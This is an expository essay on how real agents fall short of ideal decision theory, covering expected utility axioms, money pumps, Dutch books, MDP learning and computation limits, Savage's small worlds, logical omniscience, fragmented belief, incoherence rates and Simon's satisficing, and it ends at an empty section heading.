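# From ideal to realistic agents: limits on computation, learning and coherence

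## The ideal agent and three ways real agents fall short of it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The theory centres on an ideal agent, which has consistent beliefs and preferences and always takes the action with the highest expected utility, however much computation that requires. It is consequentialist in the sense that it chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, which is distinct from consequentialism as a moral theory.

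No person or machine meets this description. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon asked for an account of rational behaviour that would fit "the access to information and the computational capacities that are actually possessed" by living organisms (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). Simon thus identified two shortages, of experience and of computing power. A third shortfall, inconsistency, had come up a year earlier, when the statistician Leonard Savage restricted his own version of the theory to "small worlds", which are simplified descriptions of a decision. On Binmore's (2017) reading in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage did this because an agent can work through everything it might later learn, and make its opinions consistent, only in a small world. An agent can therefore be consistent about part of the world but not about all of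 it.

### Expected utility and the axioms behind it

Whether to carry an umbrella on a walk is a standard small example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) also uses. The walker controls the act (umbrella or none) but not the state of the world (rain or none). Each pairing of act and state gives an outcome, and a utility is a number for how much the walker wants that outcome. Suppose the numbers are these:

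| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 10 (free hands, dry) | 0 (soaked) |
| Umbrella | 7 (dry, encumbered) | 7 (dry, encumbered) |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\, u(\text{outcome of } a \text{ in } s).$$

If the walker gives rain a probability of 0.4, going without an umbrella scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and taking one scores 7, so the walker takes the umbrella. At a probability of 0.2, the scores are 8 and 7, so the walker leaves it at home. The two acts score the same at a probability of 0.3.

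The 7 comes from measuring utilities with lotteries, as Frank Ramsey did in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did later. We set the best outcome at 10 and the worst at 0, then find the gamble between them that the walker considers exactly as good as the encumbered dry walk. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of the best outcome, the dry walk is worth 7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 leaves the same acts ranked highest.

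This method already assumes that the walker judges gambles by their expected utility. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern removed the assumption by starting from preferences between lotteries and asking which preferences behave as if they came from such a calculation. They needed four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
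- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place as one prize of a larger lottery, with everything else in that lottery unchanged, never makes the lottery worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The theorem places no limits on what the agent may want, and it lets us derive numerical utilities for outcomes from the agent's choices, provided that the probabilities are given, as they are in a casino.

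Every axiom except transitivity has an obvious weakness, and even transitivity has critics. The most famous counterexample is to independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. When tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing either way, the same people prefer winning $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 over winning $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires 0.34 u(2,400) to exceed 0.33 u(2,500) and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Binmore recounts that Savage himself gave inconsistent answers when Allais questioned him in Paris, and revised them when he learned they were inconsistent.

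Savage's theorem, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), covers cases where nobody supplies the probabilities, such as a horse race. For Savage, an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. If an agent's preferences over all such acts satisfy six axioms, they fix a single probability for every set of states and a utility for every outcome, and the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility under them. We can infer beliefs from preferences because someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails must think heads more likely. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, plays the role of independence. Under this principle, when two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them.

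The theorem requires the agent to have preferences even over acts that nobody could perform. If one outcome is "lemonade on a hot day" and one state is "the day is cold", the agent must still rank the act that delivers that outcome in that state. The probabilities and utilities the theorem yields also need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out, the agent chooses *as if* it held them. This matters throughout the later literature because it lets one apply the ideal to a program or an animal without claiming anything about what goes on inside it.

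### Money pumps and sure-loss bets

The usual argument for satisfying the axioms is that an agent who violates them can end up giving something away and getting nothing in return. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate in 1955 with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate at $5,500, and assistant at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each offers more prestige for slightly less money, but prefers assistant to full because the difference in pay is now large. A dean who charges $20 a swap leads the candidate from full to assistant, then to associate, and then back to full. After these three swaps, the candidate has the original contract and $60 less, and still wants to swap.

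A candidate who saw all this coming would take the first swap and refuse the second. The standard pump therefore works only on the short-sighted, which critics long considered a serious objection. Gustafsson answers with a pump that works on the far-sighted. The dean announces three offers in advance, each open only if the candidate has declined the one before. The first is to keep the full professorship for a small fee, the second is to switch to associate, and the third is to switch to assistant. Accepting any offer ends the matter. The candidate reasons backwards from the third offer, where they would switch to assistant. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and the candidate would take associate. That makes the first a choice between associate and the full professorship minus a fee, so the candidate pays, even though refusing all three offers would have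 kept the same job for free. Gustafsson finds convincing pumps of this general kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

Beliefs have their own version, called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent with a degree of belief of 0.51 in some claim and also 0.51 in its denial. If its degrees of belief set the prices it will pay, the agent buys a bet that pays $1 on each, for a total of $1.02. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent loses two cents whether or not the claim is true.

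In general, betting prices permit a set of bets with a sure loss exactly when they break the laws of probability, given suitable limits on the bets. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called beliefs *coherent* if the prices based on them rule out such a loss. Here the word also covers choices, so an agent is coherent if its beliefs obey the probability laws and its choices maximise one expected utility. Coherence in this full sense is very demanding. Even a little doubt about a logical truth opens the agent to a sure loss, so a coherent agent must be logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what it believes.

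According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, being open to a loss is less bad than the stories about bookmakers suggest. An incoherent agent can decline to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and could even meet a foolish one who takes the wrong side and hands it a sure gain. The bets reveal a flaw in how the agent's beliefs fit together, but whether the agent ever loses money because of that flaw depends on its circumstances.

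### Choices in sequence, and what they cost to learn and compute

Most agents make many decisions in a row, and each decision affects the situation they face next. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. The next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a delivery robot works two rounds a day and starts each day with a full battery. On a full battery, a delivery earns a reward of 1, and half the time it leaves the battery low. On a low battery, the robot can recharge, which earns 0, or attempt a delivery, which earns 1 half the time and otherwise strands the robot, for a reward of −3.

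A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history of observations. "Deliver on a full battery, recharge on a low one" is a policy. A policy's value is the expected total reward from following it. For this policy, that is 1 for the first round plus ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 for the second, or 1.5 a day. The policy "always deliver" has a value of only 1, because an attempt on a low battery earns −1 on average. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that picking the policy with the highest value maximises expected utility, with total reward as the utility. When a task has no fixed end, a discount factor keeps the total finite by shrinking later rewards. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

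The robot's owner can read off the best policy because the probabilities are known. A robot that has to learn them will make mistakes first, and there are two common ways to measure how badly it does. Regret is the total reward lost, which *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines as the expected loss from following the learner's policies instead of the best one. If a robot always delivers for 20 days and then switches to the best policy, its regret is 20 × 0.5 = 10. Sample complexity is the amount of experience an agent needs to act, with high probability, within a stated distance of the best. *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (2020) defines it as a bound, holding with a stated probability, on the number of episodes in which the policy falls short by more than some margin. With a margin of 0.1, our robot has 20 days on which it falls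 short by more than that. The two measures can give different results, since a robot that stays 0.05 below the best forever has no such days, but its regret grows without limit.

Regret also depends on what the learner is compared with. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) builds on prediction problems in which regret is measured against the best rule in a restricted class. Even that rule may be poor, so a learner can have low regret and still predict badly.

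Computer scientists use polynomial time as a formal stand-in for "feasible". A method runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below a fixed power of the size of the input. According to *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009), working backwards from the end finds the best policy in a known MDP in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, each backward step looks at 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, although there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways to assign one action to every state.

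A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a list of towns is NP-hard, and 20 towns already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. Researchers take NP-hardness as a sign that no feasible method solves every instance of a problem. But many instances, perhaps all those that anyone cares about, may still be easy.

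Solving an MDP takes time polynomial in the number of states, which is still impractical when there are too many states to list. A world with 100 yes-or-no features, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. If the agent sees only part of the state, it must also keep track of probabilities over what it cannot see, and Murphy calls computing the best policy in that case "wildly intractable".

### Splitting the shortfall

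Limited computation and limited experience are easy to tell apart in extreme cases. A chess player who knows the rules needs no further experience, in principle, to determine the best move. A program could find it by searching the game to the end, but Russell and Subramanian (1995) estimate in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the answer would come perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too late. A gambler in front of two slot machines with unknown odds has almost nothing to calculate and lacks only data. Foster and Rakhlin give a medical example, in which a doctor sees how patients respond to the treatment they receive but never how they would have responded to another.

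Most agents suffer from both limits, and a simple identity separates them:

$$\underbrace{V_{\text{possible}} - V_{\text{achieved}}}_{\text{shortfall}} = (V_{\text{possible}} - V_{\text{feasible}}) + (V_{\text{feasible}} - V_{\text{achieved}}).$$

The best possible value is the value achieved by the best rule of behaviour, regardless of how anyone would compute it. The best feasible value is the value achieved by the best program the agent's machine can run in time. Russell and Subramanian call this standard bounded optimality. Neither bracket can be negative, because the feasible rules are a subset of all rules and the agent's own program is one of the feasible ones.

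A toy example combines two separate illustrations from Russell and Subramanian. One is an automated mail sorter that must route each letter before the next arrives. The other is a set of three abstract decision rules, of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. Suppose these rules are the sorter's three procedures for reading an address, a perfect sorter would score 1, and the next letter arrives after 6 seconds. The best the sorter can do is run the 5-second procedure, which scores 0.5. If it still runs the 2-second procedure because it has not handled enough letters to learn that the 5-second one reads better, it scores 0.2. Its shortfall of 0.8 is then 0.5 from limited computation and 0.3 from limited experience.

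If the machine's speed doubles and nothing else changes, the slowest procedure takes 3.5 seconds and fits within the time limit, so the best feasible value rises to 0.7. Every letter still goes to the same bin, so the total shortfall is still 0.8, but part of what was a hardware problem is now a learning problem. Hardware accounts for 0.3 of the shortfall and learning for 0.5.

This split only subtracts a number and adds it back, so it should not be treated as a theorem about minds. The second bracket is the whole gap between the agent and its best program, which may come from lack of experience or from careless design. The split also depends on what the two benchmark agents know. Suppose one of two switches pays 1 and the other pays 0, and the agent has no clue which is which. Its expected payoff on the first try is at most ½. If the benchmark agent knows the right switch, as it does when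 one measures regret, the missing ½ counts as a loss due to inexperience. If the benchmark is the best agent with the same ignorance, there is no shortfall. The second bracket can therefore measure lack of experience only if both benchmark agents know the environment.

### Coherence in part of the world

Partial coherence, which holds only over some states, propositions, options or contexts, does not fit into either bracket. The identity uses one scale of value, which Russell and Subramanian place outside the agent, where it defines the problem the designer wants solved. On that scale every agent has a single shortfall, which doesn't show where its losses occur. If half the addresses are printed and half handwritten, a mail sorter that scores 0.5 on both kinds has the same shortfall as one that scores 0.9 on printed and 0.1 on handwritten addresses. But a post office that could send its handwritten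 letters elsewhere would much prefer the second.

A real agent's choices may also fail to pursue any single goal when taken together. Suppose someone pays a cleaner $50 to save an hour at home and on the same day accepts an extra hour of work for $20. The person's choices at home may all fit one constant price for an hour of free time, and the choices at work may all fit another, but no single price fits both. The person ends the day with as much free time as before and $30 less, as in a money pump, though nobody set out to exploit them. More data or faster thinking might not help, because the choices within each setting may already be consistent. If the person never traded between the two settings, the inconsistency would lose them no money and might never be noticed.

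One can object that an hour of scrubbing floors and an hour at a desk are different things, and that the person is coherent once the outcomes are described that way. Philosophers have had the same dispute over transitivity. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, and the three preferences form a cycle. Larry Temkin sees no reason why they should not. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes what the buyer is getting, the description of the option should include that change, and if it doesn't, the cycle is a mistake. But redescription needs a limit because, as Gustafsson observes, any sequence of choices is consistent if we can redescribe outcomes freely. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, which is sensible but presupposes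 an answer to what rationality requires. So a finding that an agent is coherent at home but incoherent overall always depends on an earlier decision about which differences between outcomes count.

Partial coherence doesn't always need fixing. Binmore points out that physicists know quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain and no single theory yet does as well.

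## Coherence within part of the world, from 1954

Savage knew that nobody could list every state of the world, and in *The Foundations of Statistics* he described a way to leave out detail. The states of the grand world are so detailed that each one settles everything the agent cares about. A small world is a partition of these states into groups, with each state in exactly one group and each group treated as a single state. In the umbrella example, "rain" is a group that includes both a drizzle at noon and a storm lasting all day.

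Outcomes become coarser too, which can introduce errors into a small world without anyone noticing. For example, "soaked" is worse on the way to a job interview than on the way home. Savage therefore treated each small-world outcome as an act in the grand world, with a result that still depends on which detailed state is true.

### A small world with the wrong probabilities

Suppose a football fan considers only two states, a win or a loss for the home team tonight, and only one kind of prize, café vouchers that expire at midnight. This description ignores whether the café will be open. The fan thinks a win and a loss are equally likely. Because the owner likes to celebrate wins, the fan expects the café to open with probability 0.4 after a win and 0.8 after a loss. Each voucher is worth 1 if the café is open.

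| Grand-world state | Probability | Worth of a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Win, café open | 0.2 | 1 |
| Win, café closed | 0.3 | 0 |
| Loss, café open | 0.4 | 1 |
| Loss, café closed | 0.1 | 0 |

A bet that pays *m* vouchers on a win and *n* on a loss has an expected utility of 0.2*m* + 0.4*n*. The fan therefore ranks bets exactly like someone who cares only about the number of vouchers and thinks a loss twice as likely as a win. These preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms. (One axiom requires states that can be divided as finely as we like, which we can provide by adding a spinner unrelated to the match.) Savage's theorem then assigns a win a unique probability of ⅓, although the fan believes it is ½.

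In general, if P(B) is the grand-world probability of a group of states B, and k(B) is the average worth of a unit of prize within that group, the small world gives

$$Q(B) = \frac{P(B)\,k(B)}{\sum_{B'} P(B')\,k(B')}.$$

The two probabilities agree only if a prize is worth the same, on average, in every group. Savage called a small world that passes the axioms but gets the probabilities wrong a *pseudo-microcosm*. The error doesn't change the fan's choices as long as the fan bets only for vouchers, but it can when the fan uses the ⅓ elsewhere. For example, the fan would value a cash bet that pays $10 on a win at $3.33 and refuse to pay $4 for it, although the bet is worth $5 by the fan's real beliefs.

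Offering cash as well as vouchers reveals the problem, which no pattern in the voucher bets alone can do. If a dollar is always worth 1, the fan prefers 60 cents to a voucher after a win, but a voucher to 60 cents after a loss. The ranking of prizes then depends on the state, which one of Savage's axioms forbids. The fan can fix this by including the café in the description, but other ignored details may cause the same problem. Savage thought it unlikely that anyone would be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but admitted he had no practical test for one.

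### Why Savage stayed in small worlds

Savage nevertheless called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside small worlds. As Binmore reads him, Savage objected because the axioms describe only an agent that has finished turning its gut feelings into consistent opinions.

Suppose an agent thinks E is more likely than F, and then learns B, which is true whenever either of them is. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating probabilities on evidence, divides both probabilities by P(B), so E remains more likely. An agent that had already thought through the consequences of B would have no good reason to switch to F. But an agent that never had time to think about B should do so now, and may well conclude that F is more likely. Binmore's example of such a surprise is the credit crunch of 2007–2008. Experts can't solve the problem by thinking harder beforehand, because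 they will always miss something. Nobody blames Newton, for example, for not having worked out what to believe if velocities near the speed of light turned out not to add up in the usual way.

Rival theories face the same difficulty. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, defends probabilistic decision theory against supporters of Conviction Narrative Theory, a psychological account on which people facing deep uncertainty choose by the stories they find convincing. Greco accuses them of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic models for failing on grand-world problems but praise their own theory for how it treats small-world ones. The trouble probabilistic decision theory has with large worlds is therefore no argument for a competitor that has the same trouble. This doesn't refute Binmore, who rejects only the claim that Savage's theory is the one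 rational way to decide in every situation, and still considers it at least arguably as good a modelling tool as any other.

### The bet on a digit of pi

Making the world smaller doesn't ease the logical demands of coherence. A bet on a remote digit of π needs a world of only ten states, one for each candidate value, but nine of them are mathematically impossible, and a coherent agent must give those nine a probability of zero. Savage raised this case in 1967, and *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) quotes the passage. To obey the theory fully, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even though this would be "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize involved".

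Suppose guessing the digit correctly wins $10. Someone with no idea gives each digit a probability of 0.1, so a guess is worth $1 and knowing the digit would be worth another $9. Spending $5 to compute it would be sensible, but spending $50 would be foolish. Savage's theory supports neither judgement, because its ideal agent is already certain of the digit and so would pay nothing to compute it.

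Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a starker case. John Watson has seconds to solve a logic puzzle that takes experts hours, or a bomb will go off. Professor Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within reach. On the standard theory, Watson is already certain of the solution, and looking at the note takes a little effort, so he shouldn't look.

### Hacking's repair

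The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed holding agents only to the logical facts they know. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci, 2018) restates the idea as a rule that you must be certain of a logical truth only if you know that it is one. Likewise, your credence (degree of belief) in "A or B" must equal the sum of your credences in A and B only if you know that A and B can't both be true.

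A bookmaker could exploit this. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.3 in C, and hasn't noticed that C is a complicated way of writing "A or B". A bookmaker who has noticed sells the agent a bet that pays $1 if A is true, for 50 cents, and buys from the agent a bet that pays $1 if C is true, for 30 cents. The agent loses $1.20 if only B is true and 20 cents in every other case. But as far as the agent can tell, A could be true and C false, and then it would gain 80 cents. Whether the loss is certain depends on which cases we count. Hacking counts every case that the agent has not yet ruled out, so on his view the loss is not certain.

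By de Finetti's theorem, credences avoid a sure loss over a set of cases if and only if they are a weighted average of the patterns of true and false in that set. If the agent thinks that three claims A, B and C are unrelated, there are eight patterns, and any credences are an average of those. Once the agent sees that C means "A or B", four patterns are left, and its credence in C must be at least as high as its credence in each of A and B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If it then learns that A and B exclude each other, its credence in C must equal the sum. Learning logic therefore rules out cases, as learning from observation does.

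To explain why an agent would ever learn logic, Hacking pointed to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by receiving free information before a choice, and expects to do better if the information might change the choice. If the information isn't free, the agent should get it when the expected gain is larger than the cost. For the bet on π, this sensibly means computing at $5 and guessing at $50. It also explains why an agent that could reason instantly and for free would have to know all of logic.

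### Local languages

Daniel Garber approached the problem in 1983 through an example from the history of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Einstein then showed that general relativity entails this shift. His result made the theory more credible, even though the shift itself was already known. That couldn't happen if everyone already knew everything a theory entails.

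Garber gave the scientist a limited language suited to the problem in hand, and added sentences of the form "the theory entails the shift". The model treats such a sentence as a single unit, so the scientist can be unsure of it. For example, suppose a physicist who is certain of the shift has these credences:

| | Theory entails the shift | Theory doesn't entail it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
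| Theory false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Before the calculation, the physicist's credence in the theory is 0.3. Learning of the entailment rules out the right-hand column and raises that credence to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

Garber's physicist is still logically omniscient within the local language. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring repeat the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that even a small language contains logical truths too complicated for anyone to recognise. A truth table for 20 basic sentences has more than a million rows. In 2004 Haim Gaifman weakened the requirement further, asking for coherence only over a limited set of sentences that the agent is working with.

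### Do the weakened norms require anything?

Hacking's proposal has the opposite problem. It doesn't require any inference, however simple, because Hacking feared that doing so would bring omniscience back. Skipper and Bjerring conclude that his agents don't have to show any logical competence. Eells had similarly complained that, on this view, a person counts as rational as long as they are unaware of their incoherence. Good's theorem helps only partly, since an agent with odd enough credences may expect to gain nothing from thinking.

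Dogramaci raises the objection against a related proposal by Robbie Williams, which replaces logically possible worlds with worlds that *might* be actual as far as the agent is concerned. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of ½, snow ½, and "rain or snow" ¾. If they think rain and snow exclude each other, they have made a mistake. But we can always interpret them instead as giving probability ¼ to getting both. Dogramaci argues that this interpretation has no drawbacks, so it is always the right one and nobody ever breaks the rule.

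The argument works only if an agent's credences are our only evidence of what it has ruled out. A student might fill in a truth table, see "true" in every row, and remain only 50% confident in the formula. That student does break the rule, because the student's own work has excluded every case in which the formula is false. Dogramaci allows for a defence along these lines, but prefers to go back to Hacking and tie the norms to knowledge, which isn't up to the agent in the way that "might" seems to be.

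Dogramaci makes two changes to Hacking's version. The first is that the norms depend on what you are in a position to know, since otherwise you could escape a requirement by refusing to believe the obvious. The second is that they cover only claims you have considered or ought to have considered. This comes from Gilbert Harman, who pointed out that it is a bad idea to clutter one's mind with trivial consequences such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". Nobody has to take an interest in Fermat's last theorem. But a hiker who is sure that there is a grizzly cub nearby, and that anyone near one is in danger, ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and is irrational if she doesn't conclude that she is.

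A simpler rule would be to require agents to respect every obvious entailment and excuse them from the rest. It fails because obvious steps add up. If A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, an agent that respects each step has

$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n),$$

where q is its credence. It therefore also respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, which may be a theorem that took mathematicians centuries to prove. Elga and Rayo and Skipper and Bjerring both give versions of this argument, and it rules out any halfway standard of this kind for a single set of credences at a single time.

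Skipper and Bjerring respond by defining competence in terms of what an agent could come to believe after *n* steps of reasoning, with no logical constraints on what it believes now. Suppose an agent is certain that rain makes the road wet and that a wet road is slippery, gives rain a credence of 0.7, and has never thought about slipperiness. One step can take it to a credence of 0.7 in a wet road, and a second step to 0.7 in a slippery one. If the agent can manage only one step, it can't reach the second conclusion. An agent with *n* = 0 can't reason at all, and as *n* grows without limit the agent becomes omniscient. The chain argument doesn't apply here because a conclusion reachable in *n* steps can have consequences that aren't. Counting steps is crude, as Skipper and Bjerring admit, and it shows which conclusions an agent could reach but not which ones it should bother to reach.

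### Beliefs in fragments

Elga and Rayo accept the chain argument and drop a different assumption, that an agent has only one set of credences at a time. The idea goes back to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker in the early 1980s. Suppose two people who know the word "dreamt" see a crossword entry of six letters ending in MT. One fills it in and the other is stuck, though both would spell the word correctly in an essay and say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT. They have the same information, but the second person can't retrieve it for this task.

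Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an *access table*. Each row gives a kind of situation and the person's probability function in it, and an ideal agent's table has only one row. The stuck solver's table might have one row for when "dreamt" is in mind, with a credence of 0.95 that some English word fits the entry, and another for when it isn't, with a credence of 0.1. Each probability function is coherent on its own, and the person should maximise expected utility using the one for their current situation.

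One reason to keep the rows coherent is that ordinary standards of rationality allow ignorance of a hard theorem but not every mistake. Someone who understands the word "and" can't reasonably think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". Another reason is that without coherence it is unclear what expected utility would mean. Suppose a pianist can press a key with the ring finger of the left hand, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If the pianist's credences can differ between these two descriptions, the same movement can have two expected utilities, and the theory needs a rule for which one counts. Elga and Rayo don't claim that this is impossible, but a coherent row avoids the problem.

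A logically competent agent must have each obvious entailment available when it is attending to the sentences involved, but no single row of the table needs to contain all of them. Gottlob Frege understood every axiom of his system of logic but did not see that they led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell pointed it out in a letter. On this account, each obvious consequence was somewhere in Frege's table, but no row contained enough of them for him to see the contradiction.

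Reasoning then consists of turning one's attention to one thing after another. In Elga and Rayo's example, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that wins £100 if a long formula about the weather is true. If his initial credence in the formula is 0.2, he expects to gain £15 from the bet. He then works through the formula's parts. The first means that it is sunny, the last that it is windy, and the middle that it is not both. Each step adds logical information to every row of the table, and by the end the formula has a probability of zero and Watson keeps his £5. Attending to a part of the formula is itself an option with an expected utility, so the theory can justify Watson's decision to think before betting.

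Elga and Rayo also allow the rows to differ in values. The person who hires a cleaner and then works an extra hour for less money has a table with two rows, and is rational in each. But someone who is rational in each row can still lose money between rows. The crossword solver might pay 95 cents for a $1 bet that some English word fits the entry, and later, when "dreamt" doesn't come to mind, sell the same bet for 10 cents, for a sure loss of 85 cents.

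Elga and Rayo acknowledge two weaknesses in their theory. The first is that even local coherence can be too demanding. A poker player may know that the chance of an ace is 4/52, of a heart 13/52, and of the ace of hearts 1/52, without immediately seeing that the chance of an ace or a heart is 16/52. The theory requires the player to see this as soon as they attend to "it's an ace" and "it's a heart". The second is that it is unclear how finely to divide situations into rows of the table. With enough rows, any behaviour becomes coherent within each row, and the table merely lists what the person does. Elga and Rayo want rows fine enough to capture the person's rational dispositions and coarse enough to explain them, which leaves a good deal to judgement.

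Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, thinks that fragmentation is on the right track but too simple. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knew how every piece moves and would learn nothing new from any single step of an explanation. The player can usually combine two or three facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. The facts may also be stored in a form that is hard to convert into the one the task needs, or the player's memory may be poorly indexed. An access table records which information is available in which situation, but not why. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave this open, just as standard decision theory leaves open how a brain stores probabilities. The merit of that choice depends on whether one can predict failures of access without a theory of memory, and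 Schwarz is unsure that any simple general model could do so.

### Measuring incoherence

All these proposals sort credences into acceptable and unacceptable. One can also ask how incoherent an agent is. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation would consider 60 cents a fair price for a bet on either one that pays $1 if it wins. In a Dutch book, they buy both bets for $1.20 and get back $1, a sure loss of 20 cents.

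With $1,000 bets they would lose $200, and so would someone with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 if the bets were $10,000 each. Without some limit on the bets, every incoherent agent can lose any amount, and the size of the loss tells us nothing. In 1999 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane therefore proposed to measure a *rate* of incoherence, which is the largest sure loss divided by some measure of the size of the bets. The choice of divisor matters. Compare the first person with someone who gives a credence of 0.13 to each of ten claims, exactly one of which must be true:

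| Credences | Sure loss with $1 on each claim | Divided by the largest stake | Divided by the total stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in a claim and in its negation | $0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.13 in each of ten claims | $0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The second person is more incoherent by one measure and less by the other. Dividing by the total stakes gives something like an average, so an agent with twenty unrelated pairs of credences at 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.10, the same as an agent with one such pair. Dividing by the largest stake gives the agent with twenty pairs a score of 4 and the agent with one pair a score of 0.2. The philosopher Julia Staffel argued in 2015 that a measure should capture how incoherent an agent's credences are overall, which favours dividing by the largest stake. Apart from betting, the score this gives is also the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent,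 such as lowering both 0.6s to 0.5. Since 2023 researchers have similarly scored the choices of language models for consistency.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, return to Savage's problem of how anyone can learn just by thinking or computing, and suggest rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about mathematics. By the strict standard, a bettor who gives every candidate for a digit of π a credence of 0.1 is incoherent. They would sell a $1 bet on the true digit for 10 cents and lose 90 cents, a rate of 0.9 of the total stakes. If some calculation raises their credence in the true digit to 0.4, the rate falls to 0.6. The rate therefore reflects their progress, while under the standard theory they are simply incoherent both before and after the calculation. But working out these rates requires knowing the digit, so the bettor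 would have to finish the whole computation first, and a single bet may not be worth that much effort. The standard in logical induction, a theory from 2016, is instead how an agent does over a long run of such bets.

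## The best program a machine can run, from 1955

A bettor who must first decide how much computing to do for a bet has a second problem to solve besides the bet itself. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon avoided this extra problem by making the goal easier. Someone selling a house, for example, might consider any price of $15,000 or more satisfactory and accept the first offer to reach it. Simon called this stopping rule *satisficing* and the threshold the seller's *aspiration level*.

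One can object that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied that sellers often can't compare the two, because they must accept or refuse each offer before they see the next. That leaves the matter of where to set the aspiration level. Suppose every offer is equally likely to be $13,000, $14,000, $15,000, $16,000 or $17,000, and finding each buyer costs $300:

| Lowest price the seller accepts | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average after costs |
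|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | 1.25 | $15,500 | $15,125 |
| $15,000 | 1.67 | $16,000 | $15,500 |
| $16,000 | 2.5 | $16,500 | $15,750 |
| $17,000 | 5 | $17,000 | $15,500 |

A threshold of $15,000 earns only $250 less than the best one, and the seller can follow it without knowing anything about the market. Finding the best threshold, however, requires a forecast of the offers and some arithmetic. Researchers calculated optimal aspiration levels for certain problems, as Russell and Subramanian note, but they kept the rest of the agent's design fixed. Satisficing therefore describes many real decision-makers, but it is not a general account of how a limited agent should decide.

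In chess, eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon examined fewer than 100 lines in each of two middle-game positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position against every reply. Once the player finds such a move, no further information could improve the choice, so the player never has to estimate the value of more thinking. But the method works only if a winning move exists and the player can recognise enough won positions as won.

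### Deciding how long to think

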